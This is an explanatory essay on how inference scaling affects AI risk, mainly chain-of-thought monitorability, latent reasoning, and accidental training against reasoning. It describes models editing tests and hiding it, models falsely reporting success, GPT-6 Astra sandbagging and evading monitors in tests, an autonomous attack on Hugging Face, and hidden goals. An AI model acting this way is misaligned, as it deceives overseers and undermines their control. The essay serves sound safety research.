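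High running costs limit how much a group can do with a model, but some attacks don't need much. A company with millions of customers pays for expensive reasoning on every question, while a terrorist group might need only a hundred good answers, which would cost $300,000 at $3,000 each. Ord similarly argued, when discussing thresholds, that someone could use an enormous amount of reasoning on a few important tasks. Kidd's argument applies more strongly to a thief who wants to run a rival AI company or an army of hackers than to one who wants a single weapon design.

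Most would-be thieves can also just wait for a comparable open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that, on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Ord had expected open models to matter less if users had to pay for a lot of reasoning, but the same fall in running costs has weakened that prediction.

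But three months can make a big difference. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 and GPT-6 at almost 100% in early September. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October. An attacker who needs abilities that only the newest models have still has a reason to steal one.

### Chips that run models

Kidd wrote that if a state steals a frontier model, the advantage may go to whichever country has more chips and electricity to run it. That makes chip exports more important. He thought the shift to specialised inference chips would affect both export controls and schemes to monitor computing.

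A commenter on the EA Forum, where Kidd also posted the essay, argued that this would make controls harder. Many of the start-ups trying to break into chip design, such as Etched and MatX, had concentrated on inference. The commenter didn't explain the link, but more designers mean more companies for regulators to watch and more designs that don't fit rules written around Nvidia's products. Established companies have also turned to inference chips. OpenAI has developed one called Jalapeño with Broadcom, according to *Inside AI's Need for Speed*. Ord added that labs can spread inference across many sites much more easily than training, so watching the largest data centres reveals less.

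US export rules had mainly limited chips' arithmetic speed, which matters most in training. Generating text one token at a time depends more on memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with the rules, had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

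This was the kind of adaptation Kidd had in mind, but within three months the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule set ceilings on processing power and memory bandwidth, below which officials consider applications for such chips case by case. The rule therefore covers what matters for inference, but its ceilings are high enough that Chinese companies can apply for better inference chips than the one Washington restricted nine months earlier.

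## Does reasoning in words make AI safer once the reasoning is trained?

Inference scaling could also let people check a model's reasoning by reading it. Kidd was more enthusiastic about this than about how cost affects who can use a model, and how much. If a model's ability comes from long written reasoning rather than size, more of the steps towards its answers are in plain text. Someone reading the chain of thought behind a program may find a line about cheating on the tests, whereas with only the finished program they would have to guess why the model wrote it that way.

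In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, as the policy specialist Peter Wildeford points out in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (2026). OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the attack if it had been running, Davies and Bearman report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

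Kidd attached two conditions to his optimism. A chain of thought is not always an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, so developers would have to make it more accurate, which he thought they probably could. They would also have to avoid latent reasoning. (He hoped, too, that testers with AI assistance could stop models from hiding plans in their reasoning, or at least limit how complex those plans could get.)

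Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, and legible if a person can easily understand it. A chain can have either property without the other. Monitorability, a more practical concept, is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain.

### Reasoning that never becomes words

Kidd's example of latent reasoning was Coconut, a method from Meta whose name is short for "chain of continuous thought". At each step, an ordinary reasoning model computes a list of numbers, uses it to choose the next token, and adds that token to its input for the next step. Coconut skips choosing a token and feeds the list straight back in. The list can hold more information than a single word, but people can't read it.

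According to one of Kidd's commenters, researchers train a Coconut model to reason in words first, then replace one written step with a latent one, then two, and so on. They don't reward or punish anything in the latent steps directly, so the model keeps whatever helps it reach the right answer. Another commenter said Coconut used far fewer tokens but wasn't better overall.

Kidd thought adopting such methods in frontier models might be "a tremendous mistake". He also worried that nobody outside the labs would notice, since OpenAI didn't show users o1's chain of thought.

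Overseers could still monitor some latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes one experiment in which researchers examined the internal states of a Coconut-style model and detected misaligned reasoning even though the output looked fine. Other researchers have translated latent steps back into text, but one of these methods works only for mathematics and recovers only part of the computation.

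According to Davies and Bearman, nobody had confirmed as of November 2026 that any frontier model used latent reasoning. The nearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. A standard model passes each token through its stack of layers once, while a looped one passes it through the same block of layers several times before producing the next word. This lets the model do more computation between words, so it relies less on written reasoning.

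OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (explained in Hashim (2026), *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). If each step is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4, a 2023 model, then Astra, unlike Coconut, still has to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems.

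Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Kidd had made his optimism conditional on a ban, but by September 2026 the industry had only an informal norm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be violating that norm if the report was true.

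### What a reward does to the reasoning

Kidd wasn't sure that his hypothetical o5 would go through more reinforcement learning than GPT-6, but he saw reasons to expect it. Improving a model's reasoning might be cheaper than improving the underlying model, and long chains of thought might give the training a better signal. This worried him because many accounts of how AI could become dangerous start with heavy reinforcement learning. A system trained heavily to pursue one goal may learn that acquiring power helps with almost any goal.

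Kidd thought process-based supervision would offset much of this danger. Under outcome-based supervision, a lab rewards the right result even if the model reached it by a method nobody had thought of. If the lab instead rewards steps that a judge approves of, the model gets no reward for using a strange method, even when it works. He assumed that training a chain of thought meant rewarding its steps.

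Kokotajlo replied that "the opposite is true". He wrote that labs were already training chains of thought largely on outcomes and would do so increasingly. The loop gwern described, in which a lab keeps the transcripts that reached the right answer, is an example. Kokotajlo added that rewarding both the reasoning and the outcome is less safe than rewarding outcomes alone. A model rewarded only for outcomes will write whatever best passes information to its own later steps, and with luck people will be able to read it. If the lab also rewards reasoning that looks nice, the model may learn euphemisms that carry the same information without alarming anyone.

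Kidd accepted this, and wrote that more reinforcement learning on chains of thought "would be a negative update for AI safety".

Another commenter considered faithfulness and legibility separately. Rewarding outcomes favours faithfulness, because the model gets more reward when it uses what it has written, but works against legibility, because the model may find strategies that people don't recognise. Rewarding the process works against faithfulness, because the model is rewarded for producing a certain kind of text whatever its effect on the answer. The commenter thought combining the two would harm legibility most, and couldn't say whether it would raise or lower faithfulness.

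Suppose a lab trains two models to repair software, and rewards both when the program passes its tests. Model A gets no other reward. If it finds that it can edit the tests, it may well write this down, since the note helps with the next step and isn't penalized. But A isn't rewarded for keeping its notes readable, so after enough training they may turn into shorthand.

Model B also earns marks from a grader for reasoning that looks responsible. It still gets the full reward for passing the tests if it edits them, but it loses marks if its reasoning mentions the edits. B therefore scores highest by editing the tests and writing blander reasoning that leaves the edits out.

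OpenAI found something similar within two months of Kidd's essay. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the company's conclusion from March 2025 that optimising a chain of thought directly "can cause a model to hide its intent". OpenAI advised developers against strong optimisation of this kind on frontier models. This supports Kokotajlo's view of model B, but leaves open how readable model A's notes would remain after a very large amount of training.

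### Measuring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on this. The company built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, in which a second model, usually GPT-5 Thinking, reads a model's output and tries to predict something about its behaviour. The evaluations come in three types:

- In some, the researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint that the answer is D, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the model.
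- Others use problems that people can solve only with certain theorems. The monitor has to find evidence that the model used one of them.
- The rest include impossible coding tasks, where a model that passes the tests must have cheated.

The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores the results as

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

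The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76. Tossing a coin gives 0.25, and raising the alarm every time gives zero. (The intervention tests need an adjusted version, because a model may pick D without any help from the hint.)

Monitorability generally rose as models reasoned for longer. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Both results support Kidd's original argument.

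The pretraining experiment resembles Kidd's comparison between o5 and GPT-6. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation spanned a hundredfold range, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared their monitorability at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it took more computation to run and was slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, though, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

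OpenAI measured monitorability during reinforcement learning in two frontier training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through the Codex run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the chains of thought. OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the style or content of reasoning in these runs, so they are closer to model A than to model B. At that scale, Kidd's revised view looks too pessimistic. But Guan and colleagues acknowledge that two runs can't show what happens with much more training.

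The monitors often missed false reports of success. The researchers tested for these in some tasks by removing a tool or a piece of information that the model needed. Lying about success takes hardly any reasoning, so the chain of thought may contain no sign of it.

### Reasoning that labs graded by accident

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally shown the chain of thought to the AI graders that scored each attempt in some of the reinforcement learning for models it had already released. It had advised others not to do this. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training.

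OpenAI argued that the mistake had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded chains of thought. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model, and the reasoning didn't change substantially in the ways OpenAI tested.

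Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft, mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused about deploying the models. The remaining concern was about damage too narrow for OpenAI's tests to detect.

Imagine that the model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and that the grader marks down only those. The penalty then affects

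0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip.) Over time, the model might stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so its monitorability score wouldn't move. Fifteen in a million sounds negligible, but the reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would make 150 million affected ones.

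The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to leave out this sort of thing. Even if they had, their reasoning would probably reveal any attempt to do something harmful. The main loss would be evidence that their goals had gone wrong. An experiment by Guan and colleagues shows that such narrow damage is hard to detect. When they penalised a model for mentioning three topics, only one of their 13 evaluations showed a drop. They suspected that the topics had rarely come up in training, so the effect may have been small.

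Anthropic had made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a LessWrong post from before OpenAI's disclosure, reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, earlier error had affected Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples. According to comments under the post, Opus 4.7 was also affected, in 7.8% of episodes, as was Opus 4.8, to a much smaller extent.

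According to the post, checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that all 100 look fine is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error.

One commenter doubted that the larger error mattered, because it was limited to computer use, office tasks and a few science environments, where only the finished task should count. Others replied that a grader that sees a model planning to cheat may well mark the model down anyway. The post's author suspects that these accidents weren't the main reason Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and thinks that rewards for a model's visible output probably affect its private reasoning too. If so, labs could avoid all such accidents and still make the reasoning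 less informative.

### Monitoring since Astra

The reassuring trend of 2025 didn't last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating content. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The test conditions were artificial, however, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

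Architecture may be only part of the reason. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two rough indicators: how much a model can do without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increase what a model can do without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models that predict text better can also do more without written reasoning.

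This is a problem for Kidd's argument, which assumed that labs would make models more capable through longer reasoning instead of stronger underlying models. The smaller model in his comparison may still be easier to monitor. But labs have also kept improving the underlying models, and OpenAI's pretraining gains in 2026 are the kind of progress that reduces the need to reason in words.

The UK's AI Security Institute has found a similar decline when it tested models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

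Some evidence supports Kidd's other condition, that developers can make chains of thought more accurate. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in three research models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without such damage. It is unclear whether it would work on a model like Astra, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything may not need the chain at all.

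### Looking inside the network

If the written reasoning becomes less useful, overseers will depend more on interpretability. Part of that work is labelling neurons by what they respond to, and Kidd thought this might be easier in smaller models because they have fewer neurons. But a small model as capable as a large one may have to represent just as many features. A model with 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons can give each feature its own neuron, but if it has only 100 neurons, the features have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it means a neuron can no longer be given a simple label. Kidd thought this overlap might hinder interpretability more than model size does, but he couldn't tell which effect would be larger. It is also unclear whether frontier models have become smaller.

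### Hidden goals

In January 2026, a year after the essay, Kidd discussed deception in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said he was "pretty confused" about how well AI safety was going. In his view, models understood human values better than many people had expected. They were also getting better at deceiving users, but he knew of few cases, if any, in which ordinary training had led a model to develop sustained, coherent deception. He thought the situation was better than many had imagined, though he said this six months before the Hugging Face attack.

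Kidd still worried about hidden goals. A sufficiently capable model might develop a goal of its own, realise that it was in training, and give its trainers the answers they wanted, whatever its goal was. He said the field could be in "the calm before the storm". Current models looked to him more like messy collections of habits than single-minded planners, but he thought this could change.

Kidd drew more confidence from the prospect of getting useful work out of models first. He described the main strategy in AI safety as building an "alignment MVP", or minimum viable product, a term he credited to Jan Leike of Anthropic. This would be a system good enough to speed up safety research more than it speeds up the rest of AI. Sceptics say that any AI strong enough to help would already be dangerous. Kidd thought Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had shown otherwise, at least for software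 engineering. He conceded that people who think alignment takes serious research judgement would say Claude Code was nowhere near good enough.
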